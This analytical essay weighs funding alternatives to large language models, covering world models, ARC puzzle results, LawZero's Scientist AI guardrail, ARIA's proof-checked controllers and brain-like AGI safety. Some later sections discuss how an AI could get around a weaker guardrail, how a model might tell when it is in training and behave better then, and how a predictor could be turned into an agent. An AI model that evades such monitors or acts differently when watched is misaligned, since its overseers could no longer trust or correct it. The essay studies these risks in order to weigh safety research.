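Governments are spending less on alternatives than these investors, and they sometimes fund work that investors would fund anyway. Germany's SPRIND competition, which excludes incremental improvements, is the clearest attempt to fund what investors won't. Its €125 million (about $145 million) is roughly an eighth of Ineffable's first round.

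In Britain, ARIA put £42 million into Scaling Compute, a programme that looks for ways to make AI hardware a thousand times cheaper, including chips that compute with physical processes other than ordinary digital logic. Much of this research is unattractive to investors because it may take years to produce a usable device. *Sovereign AI Fund Backs Ineffable Intelligence* (Jenkins-Smalley, 2026) reports that the country's Sovereign AI Fund and the British Business Bank also invested in Ineffable. They did so in October, six months after the company had raised $1.1 billion. The investment may give Britain a stake in a successful company, but it is hard to identify an experiment that depended on it.

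In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced more than $2 billion for its AI Next campaign, partly to get beyond systems that need huge data sets. Only some of that money counts as funding for alternatives, because the campaign also covered a good deal of ordinary machine learning. In 2022 DARPA started a programme on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

China's state-led plan backs both LLMs and brain-inspired AI. Hannas, Chang and their colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology contrast this with the American dependence on a few companies' bets. For example, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 under Zhu Song-Chun, who favours systems that learn many tasks from little data. China also began a brain research programme in 2021 with about 5 billion yuan, or some $750 million, to be shared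 between neuroscience, brain diseases and brain-inspired computing. These programmes show that a government can fund alternatives while still supporting LLMs. They haven't yet produced a rival to LLMs, which remain China's most successful AI systems.

### Whether the sums match the odds

The largest American cloud and internet companies planned to invest more than $600 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres. Research spending is much smaller, and it is the right figure to compare with spending on alternatives.

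OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. Four large developers spending at that rate would spend about $54 billion a year. Spending has grown since then and there are more than four developers, so $50 billion a year is a cautious round figure for research on large neural networks. If the companies in the table make their $3.45 billion last three years, they will spend about $1.2 billion a year.

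The earlier model with diminishing returns can now use something closer to real figures. Give LLMs a 75% chance of being the first AGI and other deep-learning designs a 20% chance, both of which are within the ranges that seem defensible. The next dollar spent on those other designs would then beat a dollar spent on LLM research by a factor of

(0.20 / 1.2) / (0.75 / 50) ≈ 11

On this calculation, world models and agents that learn by trial and error are still underfunded, even after several billion-dollar rounds.

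The calculation leaves out what the large companies spend on the same ideas. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all work on world models, and every leading LLM developer does research on reinforcement learning. If a tenth of the $50 billion actually goes to the rival approaches, they receive $6.2 billion and LLMs receive $45 billion. The advantage then falls to a factor of about two, which is well within the error of the estimates.

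The funding may also add fewer new researchers than it seems to. Four of the six co-founders Ineffable named in September had worked with Silver at Google DeepMind. Moving them to a new company has some value because it changes what they work on, but another billion dollars may mostly raise pay for the same few hundred people.

Symbolic AI is harder to assess because most of the spending is on university salaries. If 2,000 academics worldwide work on symbolic methods at $150,000 a year each, the total is $300 million a year. If symbolic AI has a 1% chance of mattering, the next dollar spent on it would be worth about twice as much as one spent on LLMs. But most of these academics study problems such as scheduling and checking computer chips, so perhaps only a tenth of the money is aimed at general intelligence, in which case the next dollar would be worth 22 times as much.

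But this is the simple model, which exaggerates the value of the first dollars. If it would take about $1 billion before returns on symbolic AGI began to diminish, the factor falls to

(0.01 / 1.03) / (0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.65

Symbolic AI certainly gets far less money than LLMs, but the logic machine is a good use of the foundation's $2 million only if its central idea is cheap to test.

### What world models and trial-and-error learning can do

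The best robot results from LeCun's approach came before he founded AMI Labs. At Meta in 2025, his colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The system picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. Octo, a robot controller trained to imitate people, succeeded in 15% and 10%. V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds to plan each action, while a world model that predicted actual video needed about four minutes. This supports LeCun's claim that a model should ignore unpredictable detail. But these tasks are much simpler than loading a dishwasher, and because Octo isn't an LLM, the result doesn't show that LLMs would do worse.

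Tech Times reports that papers from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 strengthened the theoretical basis for JEPA's training target but also found that the current models are still brittle.

World models that generate video are easier to demonstrate but harder to measure. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that an agent can move through, but the scene lasts only a few minutes and the agent can do little more than walk and jump. Oliver Cameron, the head of Odyssey, told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". GPT-2, released in 2019, wrote fluent paragraphs that soon stopped making sense. World models may not improve as quickly as GPT-2's successors did, because those models learned from text that was already on the internet, whereas some world-model companies are paying people to wear cameras on their heads while they cook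 and do laundry.

These companies also publish little about what they plan to sell. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even their partners and suppliers sometimes don't know, and suggests that the companies are deliberately keeping quiet so that competitors can't copy their plans.

Ineffable has no product, and Transformer doesn't expect it to have one for quite some time. The best recent result for its approach again comes from a large company. Several people at Google DeepMind, including Silver and his new colleague Junhyuk Oh, had a computer search for a better rule for learning by trial and error. In 2025 they reported that the rule it found beat human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari video games. Games supply an automatic score, so the result doesn't help with tasks that no program can score.

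### Puzzles as a common test

Chollet's ARC puzzles are the closest thing to a fair comparison between approaches, because people have tried almost every kind of system on them and often publish the cost.

Small recursive networks attracted a lot of attention in 2025. Such a network passes its draft answer through the same few layers repeatedly, improving it each time, so a small number of weights can do the computation of a much deeper network. The Tiny Recursive Model, from a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, has about 7 million parameters. It solved around 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2, beating many LLMs of the time that were thousands of times larger.

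Recursion may not have been the main reason for the recursive networks' scores. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored about the same as the recursive networks, 44% and 7%. Like them, it trains on the example grids from the test puzzles, with the answers hidden. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning during the test, which an ordinary transformer can also do.

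*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system by Nicky Case and Nora Danger that uses no neural network. AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids. It randomly changes a population of candidate programs and favours those that describe the data most compactly, while hand-written pattern detectors guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. NVARC's winning score had been 24.03%, although on a different set of puzzles.

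LLMs then improved far more than any of these systems.

| System | Kind | Test | Score | Cost or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Program search only | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 13.33% | $0.000035 a puzzle |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Hybrid | ARC-AGI-2, contest leaderboard | 31.53% | Contest hardware |
| Vakde's network | Small transformer | ARC-AGI-2 | 7% | Under a dollar |
| Frieder's agents | LLM that writes programs | ARC-AGI-2, public leaderboard | 87.22% | Four L4 chips for 12 hours |
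| Frieder's agents | LLM that writes programs | ARC-AGI-3, public leaderboard | 75.56% | One graphics card for nine hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | LLM | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | 62.7% | $26,000 |

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an LLM that anyone can download, to fit the contest's limited hardware. Several copies of the model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another copy inspects their answers. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams scored above 85% on the contest's private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that the winner reached 91.25%.

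AlexNot is still much cheaper to run. At an assumed 80 cents an hour for each chip, Frieder's ARC-AGI-2 run cost about $38, or 16 cents for each of the contest's 240 puzzles. AlexNot could attempt all 240 for less than one cent. But LLMs can be cheap too, and a better way of using one cut the cost of a run on ARC-AGI-3 by a factor of more than a thousand. Frieder's run would cost about $18 at $2 an hour, whereas ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a cost of $26,000 for a lower score on a different set of games.

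Case and Danger wanted to find out how far AI could go without deep learning, but they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. Their result of 13% for almost nothing is interesting. It is also by far the best recent evidence the logic team could cite, though AlexNot searches for programs rather than reasoning from written knowledge.

### Hybrids and new architectures

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2, a hybrid of a language model and a logic engine, was a real advance, but general-purpose LLMs soon overtook it. It solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2000 and 2024, while the average gold medallist would solve about 41. In July 2024, it and a second system that wrote formal proofs together reached the silver-medal standard at that year's olympiad. A year later, LLMs from OpenAI and DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard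 with proofs written in ordinary language.

New network architectures have done better commercially because they change less. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, from 2025, uses three layers of its linear attention for every layer of ordinary attention. Moonshot found that it could match an ordinary transformer's scores and generate text up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens. Pathway's Dragon Hatchling differs more from the transformer. The company reported in 2025 that it performed about as well as a GPT-2-style transformer with the same number of parameters, at sizes up to a billion. That is a respectable start, but transformers passed that size in 2019, and only a much more expensive experiment could show whether Dragon Hatchling still matches them at larger sizes.

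### Ideas that LLM developers took over

An alternative can be worth funding even if it doesn't reach AGI first, provided the developers of the winning approach adopt its ideas. Reinforcement learning is the largest example. DeepMind built its early reputation on agents that learned to play games, and Transformer describes Google as committed to this approach until OpenAI showed how far transformers could go. The approach seemed to have lost until developers used reinforcement learning to improve LLMs on tasks with checkable answers.

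This result depended on people who had worked on the subject when it was unfashionable. Sutton moved to the University of Alberta in 2003, during what he calls an AI winter, and trained a generation of specialists there with substantial public funding. Nobody could have justified that funding in 2003 by predicting that it would make chatbots better at mathematics.

Program search now uses LLMs too. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a system in which an LLM works out a game's rules and writes them as a program. Schema checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, has the LLM revise the program, and then uses it to plan the next moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it. Claude models reached 98.98% with Schema. These scores are slightly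 inflated, because when a game went badly Schema tried again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, but the improvement is far too large for that to explain it.

Schema's program is a world model that a person can read. It combines LeCun's idea of planning with predicted consequences, Chollet's idea of searching for programs, and the symbolic researchers' idea of explicit rules. Schema relies almost entirely on an LLM, whose weights did not change.

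The large companies are looking for more ideas of this kind. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. The companies can most easily adopt ideas that fit into an existing model or that a model can use as a tool. Linear attention, for example, replaces one component of a model, while a proof checker is a separate program that an LLM can call. The logic machine might be useful as such a tool. The team should therefore be able to tell the foundation what an LLM could do with the machine that it can't do with existing proof checkers and programming languages.

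The original funders' share of the credit is harder to judge. LLM developers might have found reinforcement learning or program search on their own, since both were in the textbooks. Decades of earlier research probably saved them a few years, as CIFAR's support did for deep learning.

### Whether grants are still needed

A foundation grant to a well-known world-model company is now nearly pointless, because $2 million would add less than 0.06% to the $3.45 billion that private investors have already provided. Foundations would do better to assume that investors will fund LeCun, Silver and Li.

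Most researchers can't raise money on that scale. Unreasonable Labs, which has a founder from DeepMind, raised about one-eightieth of Ineffable's total. O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, describes Louis Castricato, who had studied LLMs for eight years when he decided that only applications were left. He quit his studies at Brown University to start Overworld, a world-model company. Investors have good reasons to prefer Silver, whose earlier systems worked, but his reputation is evidence about his judgement, not about ideas he has never heard of.

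Some investors make smaller investments. LeCun and Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, have joined 224 Ventures. The fund has more than $100 million and invests $1–5 million at a time in young AI companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*). The logic team's $2 million falls within that range. But the fund is open to AI start-ups in general and needs companies that could grow very large. A team that wants to find out whether a new logic works, and to publish the answer if it doesn't, has little to offer such a fund.

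The strongest reason for grants is that a foundation can require grantees to publish their research. Chollet complained in a 2024 interview that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their research and because LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". His estimate of the delay looks wrong after the progress of the last two years, much of it on his own tests. His point about publishing has held up better, and it applies to the new companies too. If AMI Labs or Ineffable fails, it will have little reason to explain why, and the next team may repeat the mistake.

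Sutton's career suggests that basic research is well supported by jobs that let researchers keep working on their ideas. In the Sequoia interview, the host asked what had given him the conviction to keep working on reinforcement learning in 2003, and he replied, "What else are you gonna do?" He attributed his persistence to habit or vanity. He was also seriously ill and didn't expect to live long, so he was probably not thinking about the market. He needed a job that let him continue, and the university gave him one. Sequoia's interviewers have a stake in his new company and were unlikely to challenge him, but his account fits the history of neural networks in Toronto fairly well.

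Long appointments are expensive if the foundation chooses the wrong people, and it has no easy way to recognize the next Sutton. Prizes avoid that problem because anyone can enter. The ARC Prize gave independent researchers a reason to test unusual ideas and required the winners to publish their code. But a prize rewards whatever scores best now. The four teams that passed 85% shared a bonus of $150,000, while a completely new method, however promising, would have earned nothing if it reached only 13%.

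Small grants to unknown people who already have a measured result could fill that gap. Vakde's experiment cost 67 cents in computing time and AlexNot's even less, so nearly all of a grant would pay for people's time. The foundation's $2 million would support 13 researchers for a year at $150,000 each. Before the foundation commits the whole sum to one logic machine, it could ask the team to run a prototype on a public set of puzzles and compare the score with AlexNot's 13.33%.

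## When the reason for the alternative is safety

Suppose the foundation wants AGI to do what people intend, whenever it comes and whoever builds it, and doesn't want to bring it closer. Then the forecast that neural networks will reach AGI first matters a great deal for some proposals and hardly at all for others.

The forecast that neural networks will reach AGI first matters most to researchers who want to build a different AGI because it would be easier to understand or control. A safe design protects people only if somebody uses it. Other researchers expect someone else to build a different AGI and want safety methods ready for it. Even a 5% chance that such an AGI comes first may justify some preparation. A few theorists look for results that would hold for any AGI. The forecast barely affects their case for funding, which depends on whether such results are useful for understanding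 real networks.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, an early member of CIFAR's neural network programme, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger of advanced AI comes from combining intelligence, the means to act, and goals. Developers train models to imitate people, who have goals such as staying alive, and then reward the models for results, which may teach them further goals that nobody chose. Scientist AI is meant to keep the intelligence without the goals, and would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

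Scientist AI would use a neural network to make these estimates, so even a 97% chance that AGI will use deep learning is no argument against it. It is an alternative to LLM agents, and differs from them mainly in its training data and in what its training rewards.

An LLM learns which words people tend to write next. LawZero wants to turn most of the training text into reports of who said what. "The factory leaked" becomes "a local paper wrote on 3 May that the factory leaked", and the network has to estimate from such reports whether the factory really did leak. LawZero calls this contextualization. Suppose the leak has a 10% chance of being real before anyone reports it, and a paper would report it with 80% probability if it were real and 20% if it weren't. After one report, the probability is

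0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

After two independent reports it is 64%, but if the second paper merely copied the first, it stays at 31%.

LawZero also forbids its developers to reward the network for what happens after it gives an answer, a rule it calls consequence invariance. Developers may reward the network for explaining a fixed set of data well, but not for pleasing users or for making a forecast that came true because people acted on it.

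A separate program, the guardrail, decides whether to release each answer. It asks the network for the probability of some specified harm with the answer, p₁, and without it, p₀, and calculates the change in the log-odds:

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

If an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the change is about 0.7. The guardrail withholds an answer if the change reaches a limit the designers set. It could check the actions of an ordinary AI agent in a similar way.

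### How much LawZero has proved

In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument that training would very rarely produce a dangerous predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, group all the networks that training might produce by how much error they still make. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and C the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

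chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is also a billion, the formula gives no guarantee. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the safety case depends on R and C, which nobody can calculate. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors, and that C should be small because training never rewards harm. Experiments could show that R is too large, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone could never establish that it is small enough.

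They give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of networks would make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share of networks that would make them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the mistakes may not be independent. A network that underrates slow emotional manipulation would make the same mistake with every user, and the share of networks with that blind spot could be much closer to 1%. Training ought to correct the blind spot if it shows up in the data. That is a reason to trust the data and the training, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

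A guardrail that checks answers one at a time can also approve a series that is dangerous as a whole. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05, and the increases add up, a 1% chance of harm becomes 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that the total stays within a safe limit.

The argument in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. The paper also has no finished algorithm for contextualizing the data, and it leaves experimental tests of the main assumptions for later. It fairly describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. That is a good reason to run the experiments, though not enough to trust a finished system.

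LawZero's funding has grown much faster than this evidence. The lab started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). In August 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) put the total at more than $35 million. When the Canadian government first offered support, LawZero couldn't yet say how much it wanted (The Logic, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026 (LawZero, 2026), and in September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, a little over US$200 million (LawZero, 2026).

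BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computers in Canada. Canada's AI minister praised the investment for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity" as well as for safety. Like SPRIND, he had national reasons for supporting an alternative.

### Proofs that come with the plan

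ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is designed for systems whose most capable part may be an untrustworthy neural network. David Dalrymple, the mathematician who designed the programme, wants people to write a mathematical model of one part of the world, such as a power grid, and a precise statement of what must not happen. An AI would then propose a way to run the grid, with a proof that it meets the requirement. A simple, well-tested program would check the proof, and if the proof failed, a safe but less efficient controller would take over.

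The checker can be far less capable than the AI, because following a proof is much easier than finding one. But the proof applies only to the model. If the engineers forgot that storms can bring down several power lines at once, the power can still go out even if the proof is flawless. Modeling everything a general-purpose AI might do to people would be even harder, so the method looks much more promising for power grids than for AGI as a whole.

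ARIA planned to give one organization up to £18 million to develop the machine-learning part of the programme. It dropped this plan in late 2025 and concentrated on the mathematical tools, because the leading models were improving so fast that they looked likely to do the machine-learning work anyway. The progress of LLMs since then supports the decision. They now write proofs that computer checkers accept, including proofs of research results, but people still have to decide what counts as safe for a power grid. Most of the programme's output so far is mathematics and prototype software.

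Greater confidence in neural networks strengthens ARIA's case, because better networks produce better proofs. The same would be true of any alternative that sets rules for a neural network instead of competing with it.

### MIRI's search for new foundations

MIRI, the alignment research institute, tried to replace the foundations of deep learning because it thought deep learning would produce minds too opaque to align reliably. In 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced research directions that the institute had begun the year before. One was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks, so that people could understand and direct the resulting systems from the start. MIRI kept most of this work secret, partly because an insight into intelligence could help others build dangerous AI sooner.

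In April 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million over two years for its general work, MIRI's largest grant up to then. That December MIRI reported that the new directions had largely failed. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had seen some progress, but it was far too slow to justify continuing the same plan, and they began looking for something more promising. MIRI now mostly campaigns for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

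MIRI's failure shows how hard it is to replace a method that thousands of other people are improving. It doesn't show that no safer foundation exists, because the group was small and worked for about three years. MIRI's secrecy made the failure less useful, because outsiders can't tell which ideas it tried or why they didn't work, so the next group may repeat them.

### Protection from second place

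Suppose MIRI had built a transparent AGI, but two years after a company released an opaque one. By then the opaque AGI might be running businesses, writing software and designing its own successor. The transparent AGI would be too late if the opaque one was dangerous, and unnecessary if it was safe. This is the main objection to building a safer alternative, and short timelines make it stronger.

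LawZero answers that a safer system could check or advise neural networks without replacing them. But Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or the AI could find a way around it. The guardrail therefore can't arrive much later than the AGI it is supposed to control. In the short term, they plan to fine-tune an existing leading model as the guardrail while they develop the full Scientist AI. That would save time, but the guardrail would start as a model trained to imitate people, which is the kind of system they distrust.

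Even a good guardrail might stop too many harmless actions. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous. A guardrail that catches 90% of the dangerous actions and stops 1% of the harmless ones would stop nine dangerous actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. The company would have to pay people to review every stopped action, or raise the threshold for stopping an action and miss more of the dangerous ones. Developers can also use ordinary LLMs as monitors, so LawZero would need to show that its guardrail works better than these monitors at the same cost.

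A law or a pause in AI development could also make a safer alternative useful even if it would be ready later than LLMs. Companies have little reason to choose a slower, safer system, but governments could require an independent guardrail or forbid powerful agents while allowing predictors. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will agree on such rules more easily if a safer system can provide many of the benefits, which seems plausible. Government action could also change the forecast, because people who expect LLMs to reach AGI first usually assume that governments will let companies continue. If there is a 10% chance of a long pause, and a 20% chance that a safer design would be ready by the end of it, the design has a 2% chance of mattering in this way, even if it is far behind today.

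Finally, parts of the work may be useful for neural networks that other people build. LawZero's researchers switched off some of the internal activity in existing language models, or added random noise to that activity, while the models processed a particular sentence. They then asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. LawZero reports that the models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off activity in the same way during training, so a model might learn to recognize when it is in training and behave better then. Developers of LLMs need to know this even if nobody ever finishes Scientist AI. They could also train an LLM on contextualized data and see whether it becomes more honest.

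The guardrail and the experiments give LawZero a reasonable answer to the objection, but both compete with other safety research on LLMs, so a foundation should weigh a grant to LawZero against a grant for that research. The case for funding a completely separate AGI on safety grounds depends much more on a pause.

### Preparing for brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, a private research organization, expects somebody else to build a different kind of AGI, one that learns roughly the way the brain does. He expects it to be dangerous.

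In Byrnes's account, most of the human brain, including the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life. A smaller, older part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger, pain and an interest in other people, and its signals steer what the rest of the brain learns. Engineers who copied only the learning part would have to choose the drives of a powerful mind themselves. Byrnes tries to work out how the brain produces drives such as compassion, so that those engineers have something better to copy than a simple score.

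He expects this kind of AGI rather than an LLM, partly because humans invented language, farming and science without anyone to imitate, whereas LLMs get most of their abilities from human writing. People also keep learning for decades, and their brains run on about 20 watts. He concludes that a much more efficient method exists and that someone will eventually find it. In essays from 2025, he argued that this method could go from unimpressive to superhuman within a couple of years or less, on fairly modest hardware. If so, safety researchers would have to start before there was a working version to study.

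In 2026, LLMs found mathematical results that nobody had written down, which weakens Byrnes's first reason. He can reply that they did so within subjects people had already created, and that inventing a new science over many years is a harder test. His argument from efficiency is stronger. The brain proves that a better method is possible, though not that anyone will find it before LLMs reach AGI. The 20–50% chance that AGI won't be an LLM also covers world models and every other design, so 5–10% for brain-like AGI seems fair.

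That could easily be enough to justify more research. Suppose 1,000 people work on making LLMs safe and ten on making brain-like AGI safe, with a 75% chance that AGI will be an LLM and a 5% chance that it will be brain-like. If progress depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, the next person achieves more on brain-like AGI by a factor of

(0.05 / 10) / (0.75 / 1,000) ≈ 7

The number of researchers on each side is invented. The advantage would shrink if the problem needed a large team before anyone made progress, and it would grow if safety methods for LLMs didn't work on brain-like systems. Many of those methods rely on reading a model's reasoning in ordinary language, and a brain-like system might not reason in language.

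A grant made for safety reasons doesn't require confidence that neural networks will fail. A brain-like AGI might well be a large neural network that learns differently. The foundation also doesn't have to wait for a complete brain-like AGI, since a neuroscience result about compassion could be useful even if nobody copies the cortex.

### A theory for any AGI

Vanessa Kosoy tries to prove things about any system that learns and acts, whatever it is made of. Standard theories of learning usually assume that the true description of the world is among those the learner considers. No real AI can satisfy this assumption, because the world is far more complicated than the AI and also contains it. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to do without it. In their theory, a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the others open, so it allows a whole set C of probability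 distributions P. The agent picks the action a with the best worst case:

maximize over a: the lowest value of E[utility | a, P] for any P in C

Suppose one action is worth 6 for certain, while another is worth 10 if a stranger cooperates and 3 if the stranger doesn't. An ordinary agent that puts the chance of cooperation at 50% expects 6.5 from the second action and takes it. An agent with no theory of the stranger compares the guaranteed 6 with a worst case of 3 and takes the first. It gives up a little on average for a guarantee that doesn't depend on understanding the stranger. Mathematicians can then study how well such an agent is guaranteed to do as it learns more.

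Oliver Habryka, the Long-Term Future Fund manager who recommended Kosoy's $100,000 grant, could not fully understand her programme. According to the fund's 2020 report, he relied mainly on references from researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and elsewhere. Not all of them thought it was the best direction in the field, but almost all thought it was worth pursuing and that she should be funded. He also valued her other research and her detailed comments on other people's work. Good researchers on the central problems were hard to find, and he was more excited about this grant than any other in that round.

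Habryka was sensible to consult people who knew the subject, since a $100,000 grant hardly justified spending months learning the mathematics. But the field was very small, and Kosoy was a research associate at MIRI, so some of the referees probably shared her view of which problems matter. A reference from a learning theorist with no interest in AI safety would have helped check the mathematics, though not its importance.

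Kosoy has since extended the theory to agents that don't assume a special place for themselves in the world. In 2024 she published results on a version of the multi-armed bandit in which the player knows only a range of possible behaviour for each slot machine, and she and Appel later proved guarantees for a wider class of decisions. Other theorists can check and use this work, but it hasn't produced a method for training a safe LLM. It is hard to say how much of the work depended on the grant, since Kosoy and Appel had begun publishing the theory before the money arrived.

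Theory may still be valuable if the first AGI is an LLM. Open Philanthropy argued in its 2025 call that many current safety techniques work only while the AI can't completely outsmart people, and will probably break down once AI is far beyond human level. It wanted principled ways to predict how a model will behave in new situations, and compared them with the validated theories that make people trust nuclear power plants and rockets. It also admitted that fundamental research can take decades to become useful. Before anyone can apply a theorem about all learners to a transformer, somebody has to show that the transformer satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Hubinger had this worry about Reber's cautious agent. So the foundation should ask a theorist which assumption about real networks they would test first.

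### When success is the danger

The arguments for diversity mostly rest on the premise that reaching AGI is a success. A donor who thinks AGI is coming too fast will see some of the same benefits as harms. If LLMs stall, researchers gain time to make AI safe, and an alternative that ends the stall takes that time away.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that LLMs stall, and that the stall would give safety researchers ten more years, enough to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. An alternative has a 5% chance of ending the stall at once, and the AGI it produces carries the full 10% risk. Funding it raises the overall risk by

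0.2 × 0.05 × 5 percentage points = 0.05 percentage points

The better the alternative works when neural networks fail, the greater this danger becomes, so diversity is then a reason not to fund it. The danger would be even greater if nobody had studied how the new AGI worked and the risk were 20% instead of 10%.

A supporter could reply that the alternative is safer than a neural network. In this example, though, its risk would have to be below 5%, because it should be compared with the neural network that people could have built after ten more years of safety research, not with today's LLMs.

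Even Scientist AI could add to the danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and telling it what happened. Anyone who stole a very accurate predictor without its guardrail could use it to plan extremely well. LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions itself, and its proof doesn't cover their safety. LawZero should publish the proposed limits on these agents before governments pay for large training runs.

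Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing what they study. Byrnes prefers to study the brain's innate drives rather than the cortex's learning methods, because knowledge of the drives would help people control a brain-like AGI, while knowledge of the learning methods would mainly help them build one. For most grants, this approach seems better than MIRI's secrecy, since Byrnes can publish what he finds.

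The worry that funding an alternative will speed up AGI hardly applies to proof checkers, research on how to control a possible AGI, or theory that is far from any working system. It also hardly applies when investors would pay for the same work anyway, as they would at the best-known world-model companies. But a grant to an unknown team with a cheap and powerful new learning method could bring AGI much closer, so a safety donor should most carefully examine the proposals that look most exciting to someone who wants AGI.

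For the logic machine, this danger is tiny. Even on generous assumptions, the project would bring AGI forward by about nine hours on average, and people could read the machine's rules. A more likely problem is that the machine would arrive after neural networks had reached AGI, and nobody would use it. If the foundation's purpose is safety, it could offer the team a smaller grant to define safe behaviour for one real system, such as the software that orders drugs in a hospital. The definition would have to be precise enough for a proof checker to test an LLM's plans against it.
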